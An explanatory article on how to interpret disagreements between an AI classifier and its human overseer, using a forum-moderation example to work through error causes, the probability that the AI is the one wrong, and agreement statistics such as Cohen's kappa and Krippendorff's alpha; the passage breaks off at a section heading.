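# When a Disagreement Between an AI and Its Overseer Shows That the AI Is Wrong

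## What can a disagreement between an AI and its overseer mean?

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces and correcting, retraining or restricting it accordingly. The overseer is the person or panel whose judgement is used for the check, though sometimes a second AI model does this job. Even then, people usually have the final say. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes present-day oversight as ultimately resting on human judgement. Much of the training of AI models also depends on human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. When the AI and the overseer give different answers, people usually count it as the AI's mistake.

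Suppose a forum for people who repair old radios has a written policy against insulting other members. An AI and a human reviewer each judge whether every message breaks the policy. Someone comments under a photograph of a radio's wiring, "Only an idiot would wire it like that." The AI judges that the comment breaks the policy, and the reviewer judges that it doesn't. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes existing models of this kind, which take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning.

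### Possible causes

At least six different histories could lie behind the mismatch, and they call for different repairs.

| Cause | What happened on the forum | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| AI error | The writer had explained earlier in the thread that the radio was the writer's own. The AI had the whole thread and flagged the message anyway. | Correct the AI |
| Overseer error | The radio belongs to another member. The reviewer, working fast, overlooked this. | Correct the reviewer's answer |
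| Both wrong | The policy provides a third answer, "refer to the safety team", for members who pursue one another across threads. It applies here, and neither party chose it. | Correct both |
| Different information | The reviewer knows that these two members trade such remarks every week as a joke. The AI received only the message. | Give both the same material |
| Human label variation | This reviewer always lets rough talk about workmanship pass. An equally competent colleague always removes it. | Ask several reviewers and keep all their answers |
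| Ambiguous case or rule | Nothing in the policy settles whether scorn for a piece of work is an insult to the person who did it. | Rewrite the rule, or accept either answer |

Overseers can make several kinds of error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how people label data for language models, lists carelessness, misread instructions and faults in the labelling software as sources of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement that can be wrong, and distinguishes a person's temporary lapses from their lasting tendencies. A tired reviewer who misses a line will probably catch it on a second look, but asking again does not help when a reviewer lacks the background to follow a technical thread, because they will give the same wrong answer.

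An AI and its overseer can disagree and both be wrong only if the question has three or more possible answers. If the only options are yes and no, and exactly one is correct, one party must be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of two students comparing their mathematics homework, where sometimes one has the right result, sometimes the other, and sometimes neither. If the AI and the overseer give the same wrong answer, a shared error, there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to check.

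Differences in information are easy to mistake for incompetence. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Gray Area*, a study of volunteer Reddit moderators, that moderators apply the same rule differently depending on a user's history, the apparent intent and the dynamics of the community. An AI that receives a single message has none of this context. If it flags a message that a reviewer would allow, both may have given the best answer for the information they had. Training the AI to treat its answer as a mistake could do harm, since it would push the AI to allow the same words when a stranger writes them in earnest.

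The last two rows of the table need more care, because much of the literature treats them together. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between the labels that people give to one item, and avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) classes different labels as variation if they are given for valid reasons, and labels given for invalid reasons as errors. Plank's term also covers items with several correct answers. It helps to use "human label variation" only for stable differences between competent people, and "ambiguous" for a case on which the evidence or the rule permits more than one defensible answer. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Two experienced radiologists may differ year after year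 on scans that have a correct reading, while a panel from one close-knit community may all give the same answer about a message that the rule leaves open.

A rule can be ambiguous on purpose. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, borrow the term "penumbra" from legal theory for the zone around a rule's clear cases where the rule supports more than one outcome. They defend this ambiguity because very specific rules create loopholes, while general principles can cover situations that nobody foresaw. It becomes a problem when somebody scores an AI against the moderators' decisions. Where the written rule permits both removal and approval, a moderator still has to choose, often by drawing on unwritten custom, and an AI that chose the other permitted outcome gets marked wrong.

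The answer format can hide the ambiguity altogether. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) contrast two formats. Forced choice makes the reviewer pick yes or no, while the alternative asks the reviewer to mark every answer that seems reasonable, which may be both. A forum that uses forced choice will record the same "no" from a reviewer who was certain the radio message was harmless and from one who could barely decide.

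### Why one disagreement does not reveal its cause

The forum's log contains two entries for the message, "AI: yes" and "reviewer: no". Any of the situations in the table could have produced these entries. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes the same point about research that scores language models against human labels. Such a comparison can establish whether the model reproduces the labels, but when the model's answer differs from a label, it cannot show whether the model is wrong, the label is wrong, or the text can be read in several ways.

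The forum would need more observations to tell the causes apart. Showing the reviewer the message again a week later might reveal a lapse. Giving a second reviewer the same material could reveal variation between reviewers, and rerunning the AI with the members' history would test whether the disagreement came from a difference in information. No single step separates all the causes. If the second reviewer agrees with the AI, for instance, the first may have made a mistake, or the two may habitually judge messages differently. A later section covers the evidence on how to tell an ambiguous case from a mistake.

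Whether a disagreement counts as the AI's error can depend on when the record is read. In an example from Alipour and colleagues, an automated filter removed a comment because of a word on its list, a human moderator restored it, and a second human moderator removed it again. Someone reading the record after the second step would have blamed the filter, but after the third step they would have blamed the first moderator. Alipour and colleagues count the last action as correct because that decision stood. This convention is workable, but it makes the right answer depend on who acted last, and another moderator could have reversed the result again.

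### What it takes to call an answer wrong

We can say that the AI or the overseer made a mistake only if there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to the case that doesn't depend on what either of them says. The overseer's answer is separate from the ground truth, though we usually hope the two match.

Given a ground truth, we can measure how well a rater, human or machine, does. Suppose 1,000 messages reach the forum in a month and 100 of them truly break the policy. The prevalence of violations is then 10 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that a rater calls violations, so if the reviewer catches 80 of the 100, the reviewer's sensitivity is 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that a rater calls harmless, so if the reviewer passes 855 of the 900 harmless messages, the reviewer's specificity is 95 per cent.

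A single overall score would hide the difference between the two. A reviewer who passed every message would have perfect specificity and no sensitivity, yet would still judge 900 of 1,000 messages correctly. Because raters can lean towards flagging or towards passing, a message that only the AI flags may deserve quite different treatment from one that only the reviewer flags. The next section covers how these quantities combine into a probability that the AI is the one in error.

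The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which the AI and the overseer give different answers, so anyone with the log can calculate it. The log alone is not enough to calculate sensitivity, specificity, prevalence or the accuracy gap (the overseer's accuracy minus the AI's on the same cases), because these depend on the truth in each case.

### Four kinds of domain

How far a ground truth is available depends on the question. One policy can contain clauses of every kind.

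Suppose the forum forbids posting members' telephone numbers, and the AI and the reviewer disagree about whether a string of digits is a member's number. A moderator can settle this immediately by comparing the digits with the membership list. A sum or the capital of Italy can also be checked immediately. Disagreement about such questions is a reason to check the answer, and nobody has to guess who was right.

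A clause against fraudulent offers works differently. Suppose the AI flags an advertisement for a rare valve as a swindle and the reviewer approves it. They will learn whether the seller meant to deliver when the parcel arrives or fails to arrive. Forecasting is the clearest example of a domain where the truth emerges later, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses it to study when people can gain from an AI's predictions. The overseer still has to act before the truth is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes disagreements about what to believe, where one may suspend judgement, from disagreements about what to do, where waiting is itself a choice. If a forum leaves the advertisement up until the facts are known, buyers bear the risk in the meantime.

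In other cases the truth exists but nobody can check it. Suppose the policy bans messages written in order to start a quarrel. The writer either had that aim or did not, and no one else can inspect it. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of two siblings who disagree about whether the family piano was in the living room or the den. If the house is gone and no photograph survives, one of them may be right without either being able to show it. More reviewers can make an answer about the message more or less plausible, but they have no record that would settle it.

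The insult clause belongs to a fourth kind of question, in which the answer depends on a standard or on values. Whether a step in a mathematical proof follows has a definite answer, but *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that graders also have to judge whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which depends on the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad. An authority can settle such a matter by making a rule, but questions of values are harder to settle that way. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) names satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs as contested cases in content moderation, where choosing how strict to be means choosing between speech and safety. For questions like these, Chew and colleagues allow that the "true" label may differ from one person to the next, so a rater can be wrong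 only by departing from their own considered view.

The borders between these kinds are not sharp. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity, and a question's place on it can change. If the forum adds a sentence stating that criticism of a member's work is not an insult, the radio message becomes much easier to judge, and an AI that still flags it can be wrong in a way it could not be before.

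### Why the human served as the reference

Treating the human answer as correct was a reasonable shortcut while machines were clearly weaker readers, because the party that misreads far more often causes most of the disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues describe how political scientists worked before large language models, which can take instructions in ordinary language. Automated methods counted words or matched them against dictionaries. Researchers regarded these methods as rough approximations of reading, so they compared the output with labels that people had assigned by hand and treated mismatches as the algorithm's errors.

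As OpenAI explains, a traditional moderation classifier never receives the policy. It infers the rules from thousands of examples that people have already labeled. Because those labels are its only source for the rules, a disagreement with them is rarely evidence that the classifier has interpreted the rules better.

Neither reason automatically applies to a model that takes the policy as an input. Such a model may apply an exception that the reviewer has forgotten. The reviewer's task has also become harder. Shi and colleagues call the human at the end of the chain the emerging weak link, because AI outputs are growing longer and more complex while human attention under time pressure does not keep pace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that put one party in a better position to judge, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, attentiveness and freedom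 from bias. A reviewer with forty seconds per message may have less time and attention than the AI but better evidence, because the reviewer knows who the members are. Which advantage matters more has to be argued case by case.

Institutions have often skipped that argument. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) observes that such policies make people responsible for quality control over algorithms, and objects that lawmakers have largely not examined whether people can do this job. Training can rest on the same assumption. OpenAI rewarded an internal predecessor of its policy-reading models for matching the correct judgements of human experts, which makes sense only if somebody has established that those judgements were correct.

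Reversing the presumption would also need an argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should by default defer to an AI with a well-established advantage. They should withhold or revisit that deference if the question falls outside the AI's validated domain, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. The reviewer who knows about the two radio enthusiasts' running joke meets the last condition. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, takes a compatible view of English law, arguing that a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to follow a diagnostic system with a better average record, partly because good averages can conceal systematic harm to minority groups.

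Berz also wants the clinician to remain legally responsible for the decision. A forum might give its reviewers the last word for a similar reason, because its members want a human to be accountable for removals. That would be a good reason to leave the radio message up, but not to record the case as an error by the AI.

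## How likely is it that the AI is the one in error?

When an AI and its overseer disagree on a yes/no question that has a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong, and the chance that it is the AI depends on how often each errs. The AI's accuracy, a, is the share of cases it gets right, and h is the overseer's accuracy on the same cases. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to err on a case the overseer misjudges as on any other.

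A disagreement can then come about in two ways. On a share (1 − a)h of all cases, the AI is wrong and the overseer right. On a share a(1 − h), the AI is right and the overseer wrong. The probability that the AI is wrong when the two disagree is therefore:

P(AI wrong given disagreement) = (1 − a)h / [(1 − a)h + a(1 − h)]

For an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time, this works out as follows.

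| AI accuracy | Only the AI wrong | Only the overseer wrong | Disagreement rate | Probability that the AI is wrong, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 69% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 18% | 50% |
| 97% | 2.7% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 22% |

The odds that a disagreement is the AI's mistake equal the AI's odds of being wrong divided by the overseer's. If the AI is 80 per cent accurate, its odds of being wrong are 1 to 4. If the overseer's are 1 to 9, the odds are 9 to 4 that a disagreement is the AI's mistake. If developers halve the AI's odds of error and the overseer stays the same, the odds that a disagreement is the AI's mistake also halve. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of AI error as the AI improves, and once the AI is more accurate than the overseer, the overseer is more likely to be the one who is wrong.

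On some tasks, AI already makes fewer errors than lay people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with the majority answers of lay people recruited online. On 180 short factual questions, the model missed 3 and the people missed 33. If they never missed the same question, the model was wrong in 3 of the 36 cases where only one side was right. If they missed some of the same questions, the model's share of the errors in such cases was even smaller.

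The disagreement rate also falls more slowly than the AI's error rate. For yes/no questions on which the AI and the overseer err independently, *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) derives that each percentage point of accuracy the AI gains lowers the disagreement rate by 2h − 1 points, where h is the overseer's accuracy as a fraction. With the 90 per cent overseer, that is 0.8 of a point, and a perfect AI would still disagree with this overseer on 10 per cent of cases. An overseer who tossed a coin would disagree with the AI half the time, however accurate the AI became.

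A forum that scored its AI against this reviewer's answers would therefore underrate it. At 97 per cent true accuracy, the AI would match the reviewer on only 87.6 per cent of messages. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement with human labels is a lower bound on a model's accuracy, provided that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the error.

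### Without the assumption of independence

The AI's errors and the reviewer's are rarely independent, because a message that is hard for the reviewer is often hard for the AI too. (A later section covers shared errors.) However, an exact result holds without assuming independence.

Let u be the share of cases on which only the AI is wrong, and v the share on which only the overseer is wrong. With two possible answers, these make up all the disagreements, so the disagreement rate d equals u + v. Cases that both get right raise the two accuracies equally, and cases that both get wrong raise neither. The accuracy gap h − a must therefore equal u − v. Adding the two equations gives 2u = d + (h − a), and dividing by 2d gives the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong:

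P(AI wrong given disagreement) = 1/2 + (h − a)/(2d)

For the AI with 80 per cent accuracy, this is 1/2 + 0.10/0.52, or 69 per cent as before. With both accuracies unchanged, the figure also depends on how the errors overlap. If the overseer errs only on cases where the AI also errs, d drops to 10 per cent and every disagreement is an AI error. If the two never err on the same case, d rises to 30 per cent and the AI is wrong in 67 per cent of disagreements. The overlap changes how strong the evidence is, but the less accurate party is always more likely to be the one in error.

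Shi and colleagues compared the most common answer among three lay raters with the answer from Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. The raters were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and the model on 65.3 per cent. The raters alone were right on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and the model alone on 15.5 per cent. So when exactly one side was right, the model was the one in error 45 per cent of the time.

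If the errors had been independent, the two shares would have been about 21.7 and 24.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues derive the correction, which subtracts the covariance between the two sides' errors, here 9 percentage points, from each share. The overlap in errors removed many disagreements but barely changed the proportion in which each side was wrong, because the two sides were almost equally accurate.

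That closeness is partly due to how the researchers chose their tasks. They wanted tasks on which both sides make mistakes, so they kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent. For instance, they left out a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8 per cent. On a task like that, a lay rater who contradicts the model is probably wrong, unless lay raters are exceptionally good at it.

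Since u and v cannot be negative, the gap between the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's cannot be larger than d in either direction. If they differ on 4 per cent of messages, their accuracies are within 4 points of each other. At least one of them must also be wrong on 2 per cent of messages or more, because every disagreement contains an error. But d alone does not show which of them is more accurate, because it stays the same if they swap accuracies. A log with 26 per cent disagreement fits an AI that is 80 per cent accurate and a reviewer that is 90 per cent accurate, but it fits a 90 per cent AI and an 80 per cent reviewer equally well. The AI is at fault in 69 per cent of disagreements in the first case and 31 per cent in the second. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, reaches the same limit through logic. A disagreement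 rules out that both experts are fully correct, but consistency alone gives no reason to favour either of them.

A low disagreement rate also does not guarantee that either party is accurate. *Probability Contracts* (2026) reports a comparable test in which language models gave the probability of the same event in two formats. The average error of the two reports must be at least half the gap between them, but this minimum accounted for only 11 to 52 per cent of the actual error. One model setup had a gap three times as large as another's (0.194 against 0.063) but was more accurate, with an average error of 0.186 against 0.294.

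### Which of them said yes

The analysis so far has treated all disagreements alike, but an overseer can also see from the log which side answered yes.

Suppose a forum receives 200,000 messages, of which 1 per cent, or 2,000, break the policy. The AI has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the human reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. Assume their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among violations, and separately among harmless messages, an error by one doesn't change the probability of an error by the other.

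The messages that only the AI flags include 360 violations (2,000 × 0.90 × 0.20) and 9,603 harmless messages (198,000 × 0.05 × 0.97), so the AI is wrong in about 96 per cent of them. The messages that only the reviewer flags include 160 violations (2,000 × 0.10 × 0.80) and 5,643 harmless messages (198,000 × 0.95 × 0.03), so the AI is wrong in about 3 per cent of them. Over all disagreements, the AI is wrong in 62 per cent, which is far from the rate in either group.

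Harmless messages outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false flags than correct ones. Whoever flags a message alone is therefore usually wrong. Similarly, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that, at 1 per cent prevalence, a single rater who matches the expert majority on 90 per cent of cases is right in only 8 per cent of the cases they call positive.

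If violations become more common and the two raters stay exactly as they are, the pattern reverses.

| Prevalence of violations | AI wrong when only the AI flags | AI wrong when only the reviewer flags | AI wrong across all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 3% | 62% |
| 10% | 71% | 24% | 54% |
| 50% | 21% | 74% | 38% |

Even which of the two is more accurate overall depends here on how common violations are. The reviewer is more accurate when 1 per cent of messages are violations, because avoiding false alarms matters most at that rate. The AI is more accurate at 50 per cent, because catching violations matters more. A forum that tests its AI on equal numbers of violations and harmless messages, then applies the result to ordinary traffic, will blame the wrong party much of the time.

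The AI's solitary flags are still useful, even though each has a 96 per cent chance of being wrong. The reviewer missed 400 violations, and the AI caught 360 of them. If the forum recorded all such flags as AI errors and retrained the AI to stop raising them, it would lose most of what the AI adds. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compares simple rules for combining two yes/no judgements. At low prevalence, counting a case as positive only when both parties say so can do better than the human alone. With the forum's numbers and a prevalence of 1 per cent, this rule raises accuracy from the reviewer's 96.8 per cent to 99.6 per cent, but it catches only 72 per cent of violations, compared with the reviewer's 80 per cent.

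In the data of Shi and colleagues, too, who was right depended on the direction of the disagreement, but the pattern differed between tasks. One task is to judge whether an AI assistant's report about insider trading is deceptive. Sonnet was wrong in 31 of the 35 cases where it alone called a report deceptive, and the human raters were wrong in both cases where they alone did. Another task is to judge whether a household robot should refuse an instruction as unsafe. Among instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, the raters alone chose refusal 63 times and were right in 48 of them. An overseer who had learned from the insider-trading reports to distrust whoever raises the alarm alone would have misjudged most of these robot cases.

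### Averages over different types of case

The same arithmetic applies to any other feature that divides the cases. Each type of case has its own accuracies and disagreement rate, and the identity holds within each type. The overall figure is an average that weights each type by its share of the disagreements, so a rare type can largely determine that figure if the AI and its overseer often disagree about it.

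The number of answers an AI marks as true can help show whether it is the one in error. Shi and colleagues used a version of CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, that asks for a true-or-false verdict on each of several proposed answers. When Sonnet and the raters disagreed and exactly one side got the question right, Sonnet was wrong 43 per cent of the time. It was wrong in 81 per cent of these disagreements (96 of 119) when it had marked more than one answer true, but in only 13 per cent (20 of 153) when it had marked exactly one. Anyone can see how many answers Sonnet marked true without knowing which are correct. The rates differ because 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer, so a model that marks several has usually made a mistake.

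If the model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, that is a less helpful sign that the raters are right. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed. The raters won 33 of the resulting disagreements on CulturalBench and lost 17, but on a set of reasoning puzzles they won 11 and lost 17.

Hard cases can also hide a gap in accuracy between an AI and human experts. Elangovan and colleagues compared AI models with radiologists on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases detected with the share of positive calls that are correct. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored only 0.02 higher than Google's Gemini 3 over all the X-rays, but 0.35 higher on those where the five labellers had been unanimous. The reference labels were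 decided by majority vote, so they are not fully independent of human opinion. Even so, when the AI contradicts a radiologist on an X-ray that most experts would find clear, the disagreement is much stronger evidence against the AI than the overall scores suggest.

One side can also be more accurate overall without being more accurate on every task. On Xu and colleagues' test questions, excluding the easy factual ones, GPT-5-mini was 19 percentage points more accurate than the lay majority. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Together these figures imply that the model was wrong in roughly a quarter of the cases where only one side was right. The model led by 32 points on BIG-Bench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. On Hidden Agenda, a test of spotting deception, the people led by one question out of 60, which is too small a gap to suggest that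 either side is more likely to be wrong.

### More than two possible answers

With three or more possible answers, let m be the share of cases on which the AI and the overseer give different wrong answers. These cases count as disagreements, and the AI is wrong in all of them, so the identity becomes:

P(AI wrong given disagreement) = 1/2 + (h − a + m)/(2d)

The probability that the overseer is wrong is given by the same expression with a and h swapped. The two probabilities no longer add up to 1, and both can exceed one half. Suppose the AI and the overseer each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly, err independently, and pick evenly among the wrong options. They disagree on two thirds of the questions. Each is wrong in 62.5 per cent of those disagreements, and both are wrong in a quarter of them. If both were 90 per cent accurate, each would be wrong in 52 per cent of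 disagreements, close to the 50 per cent in the yes/no case.

The extra term matters most on hard questions. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored 19.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and the lay majority scored 12.5 per cent, so both must have been wrong on at least 68 per cent of the questions. Accepting the overseer's answer on this exam would usually replace one wrong answer with another. The two accuracies also no longer determine the disagreement rate, even if errors are independent, because the rate depends on whether the wrong answers cluster on one tempting option or scatter.

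When an AI and a person score on a scale, they may differ on almost every case without the differences mattering much. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that score ten aspects of scientific papers. If a model scores every paper too generously but ranks the papers as people do, a human reviewer can add little, however large the gap between their scores. The researchers also tested ways to choose three aspects for a human to assess. Choosing the three with the largest disagreement gave substantially worse predictions of a paper's final score than their own rule did.

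### What the overseer needs to know first

To interpret a yes/no disagreement, an overseer needs to know which party is more accurate on that type of case, and how large the accuracy gap is relative to the disagreement rate. To also take into account which party flagged the message, the overseer needs each party's sensitivity and specificity, the prevalence of violations, and some idea of how the parties' errors overlap among violations and among harmless messages. If there are more than two possible answers, the overseer also needs to know how often both parties give wrong but different answers. The overseer can't get any of this information from the disagreements themselves.

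In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) imagines two friends who watch a horse race and have equally good records as judges of such races. One is confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70 per cent sure of being right, the disagreement alone would be evidence that this friend is the better judge. After enough such disagreements, the friend could claim to be better without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that each friend should think the other equally likely to be right.

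Overseers who count every disagreement as an AI error make the mistake Elga warns against. If an AI and a reviewer are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they will disagree on 18 per cent of messages. A reviewer who blames the AI for all of these will record the AI's accuracy as 82 per cent and their own as 100 per cent. More data will make these figures more precise without correcting them.

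One remedy is to establish the truth for a random sample of disagreements by some means other than the reviewer's opinion. By the same identity, the reviewer's accuracy minus the AI's equals d(2w − 1), where d is the share of messages on which the two disagree and w is the share of sampled disagreements in which the AI was wrong. If they disagree on 12 per cent of messages and the AI was wrong in 30 of 100 sampled disagreements, the AI is about 5 points more accurate than the reviewer. This comparison doesn't require checking the cases on which they agree. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes learning algorithms that save effort in a similar way, by requesting the true label only for cases on which the remaining candidate rules disagree.

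A sample of disagreements shows which party is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. The sample in this example is compatible with accuracies of about 96 and 91 per cent, and also with 75 and 70, because their shared errors never appear as disagreements. The method also requires knowing the correct answers for the sampled cases, which a forum cannot get for every clause of its policy.

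## What do agreement statistics show, and what do they hide?

Working out the right answer in even a hundred disagreements takes time, so people who check an AI often just report how well its answers match a human's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which the two give the same answer. It can be high even when the AI isn't judging the cases at all. If a forum's reviewer flags 5 messages in 100, an AI that approves every message without reading it will agree with the reviewer on 95.

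### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, discounts the agreement that their habits alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no". Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Agreement equal to chance gives 0, which is what the AI that approves everything would get.

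Suppose instead that the AI and the reviewer each flag 5 messages in 100, but never the same ones. They agree on the other 90. Chance alone would give 90.5 per cent agreement (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), so kappa is slightly negative. If each flags half the messages and they still disagree on 10, kappa is 0.80.

| | Both yes | Only AI yes | Only reviewer yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
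|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flags | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed share of mismatched pairs of labels, and D_e is the share expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. For the two rows above, alpha also comes to −0.05 and 0.80. Alpha's advantage is that it allows for varying numbers of raters and for cases that some raters never saw, as *KαLOS finds Consensus* explains. It also has a version for ordered scales, which treats scores of 4 and 5 as closer together than scores of 1 and 5.

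### The prevalence problem

*AdversaBench* (2026), a study that uses AI judges to confirm other models' failures, notes that people usually call a kappa above 0.8 strong agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. These labels are risky because kappa depends on how common violations are as well as on the raters. For example, the AI from the previous section has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and their errors are conditionally independent.

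| Prevalence of violations | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

Raw agreement falls and kappa rises from row to row, even though neither rater changes. *AdversaBench* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) with naming this the high-agreement, low-kappa paradox. When one label dominates, chance agreement is close to 100 per cent, so a few mismatches remove most of the small margin above chance that kappa measures.

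Some researchers therefore drop kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out because the labels in its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports raw agreement and two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For yes/no questions, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, and AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as the labels become more unbalanced. Both avoid the collapse, but they can make agreement look stronger than it is. In the "few flags" row above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, although the AI and the reviewer never flagged the same message. Kappa's −0.05 is the more useful warning there, because the log contains no evidence that the two are detecting the same thing. Publishing all four counts is better, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from them.

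### Why no coefficient says who is wrong

Like the disagreement rate, these statistics stay the same if the two raters swap places, so none of them shows which rater is wrong. Kappa multiplies the raters' rates, so their order doesn't matter, and alpha pools the labels without recording who gave them.

In a case study, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* compares two classifiers meant to keep controversial questions away from a company's chatbot. Of 7,795 questions, both models flagged 64, neither flagged 6,720, Model 2 alone flagged 988, and Model 1 alone flagged 23. Raw agreement was 87 per cent and kappa was 0.09. Kappa would have been the same if Model 1 alone had flagged the 988 and Model 2 alone the 23, so it doesn't show which model flagged more. It was also bound to be low because the models flagged at such different rates. Even if Model 2 had caught everything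 Model 1 flagged, with both flagging as often as before, kappa would have reached only 0.13.

McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement, confirmed that Model 2 flags questions significantly more often than the other model, but it doesn't show which model is right. To choose between them, the researchers showed 50 of the questions that only Model 2 had flagged to 80 people resembling the chatbot's users. These people mostly judged that the questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, so the researchers preferred Model 2. Their choice depended on evidence from outside the two models' answers, and that evidence was noisy, with an alpha of only 0.21 among the participants.

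### People as the yardstick

People disagree with each other too, so a natural yardstick for how much a good AI should agree with its overseer is how often two people agree on the same cases. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 85 per cent of yes/no cases and err independently. They are both right on 72.25 per cent of cases and both wrong on 2.25 per cent, so they agree on 74.5 per cent. An AI that never made a mistake would agree with each reviewer on only 85 per cent of cases, so a forum that required 90 per cent agreement with its reviewers would reject it.

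If the AI's errors are also independent of the reviewers', and each reviewer has accuracy h, then the AI's accuracy a fixes the difference between the two kinds of agreement:

AI–human agreement − human–human agreement = (2h − 1)(a − h)

When h is above one half, the difference is positive if the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, zero if it is equally accurate, and negative if it is less accurate. Under these conditions, if the AI agrees with reviewers as often as they agree with each other, that is good evidence that the AI is as accurate as they are.

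When reviewers share errors, higher agreement with them doesn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Suppose 10 per cent of messages contain sarcasm that misleads every reviewer in the same way, and each reviewer is independently right on 90 per cent of the rest. The reviewers are then 81 per cent accurate and agree with each other on 83.8 per cent of messages. A perfect AI agrees with each reviewer on only 81 per cent, less often than the reviewers agree with each other. An AI that misclassifies the same sarcastic messages, and otherwise errs as often as a reviewer, matches the reviewers' 83.8 per cent agreement rate but is only 81 per cent accurate.

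The comparison can also reverse on cases that people usually get wrong, even if all errors are independent. Suppose each reviewer catches only 40 per cent of a subtle kind of violation. Two reviewers agree on 52 per cent of these messages, mostly because both miss the violation. An AI that catches every violation agrees with each reviewer on only 40 per cent. On these messages, the AI agrees with reviewers less often as it improves. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a forum most needs the AI's help with subtle violations.

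Averaging over several people hides differences between them. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 17 kinds of error in the recorded work of AI agents, and had two people separately label 42 of the records. The two people agreed with each other on 86.8 per cent of the yes/no decisions, with a kappa of 0.47. The model agreed with them on 88.0 per cent on average, with a kappa of 0.54, so by this comparison it looks as good as a person.

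However, the model agreed with one annotator on 84.5 per cent of decisions and with the other on 91.5 per cent. The second annotator may be more accurate, or may have habits similar to the model's. The next section covers latent class models, which are meant to separate such explanations. Because most decisions were "no", Zhou and colleagues also looked at the errors the annotators had marked. The model found 55 per cent of those marked by the first annotator and 75 per cent of those marked by the second, which is much less reassuring than 88 per cent agreement.

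### Tests for replacing a human annotator

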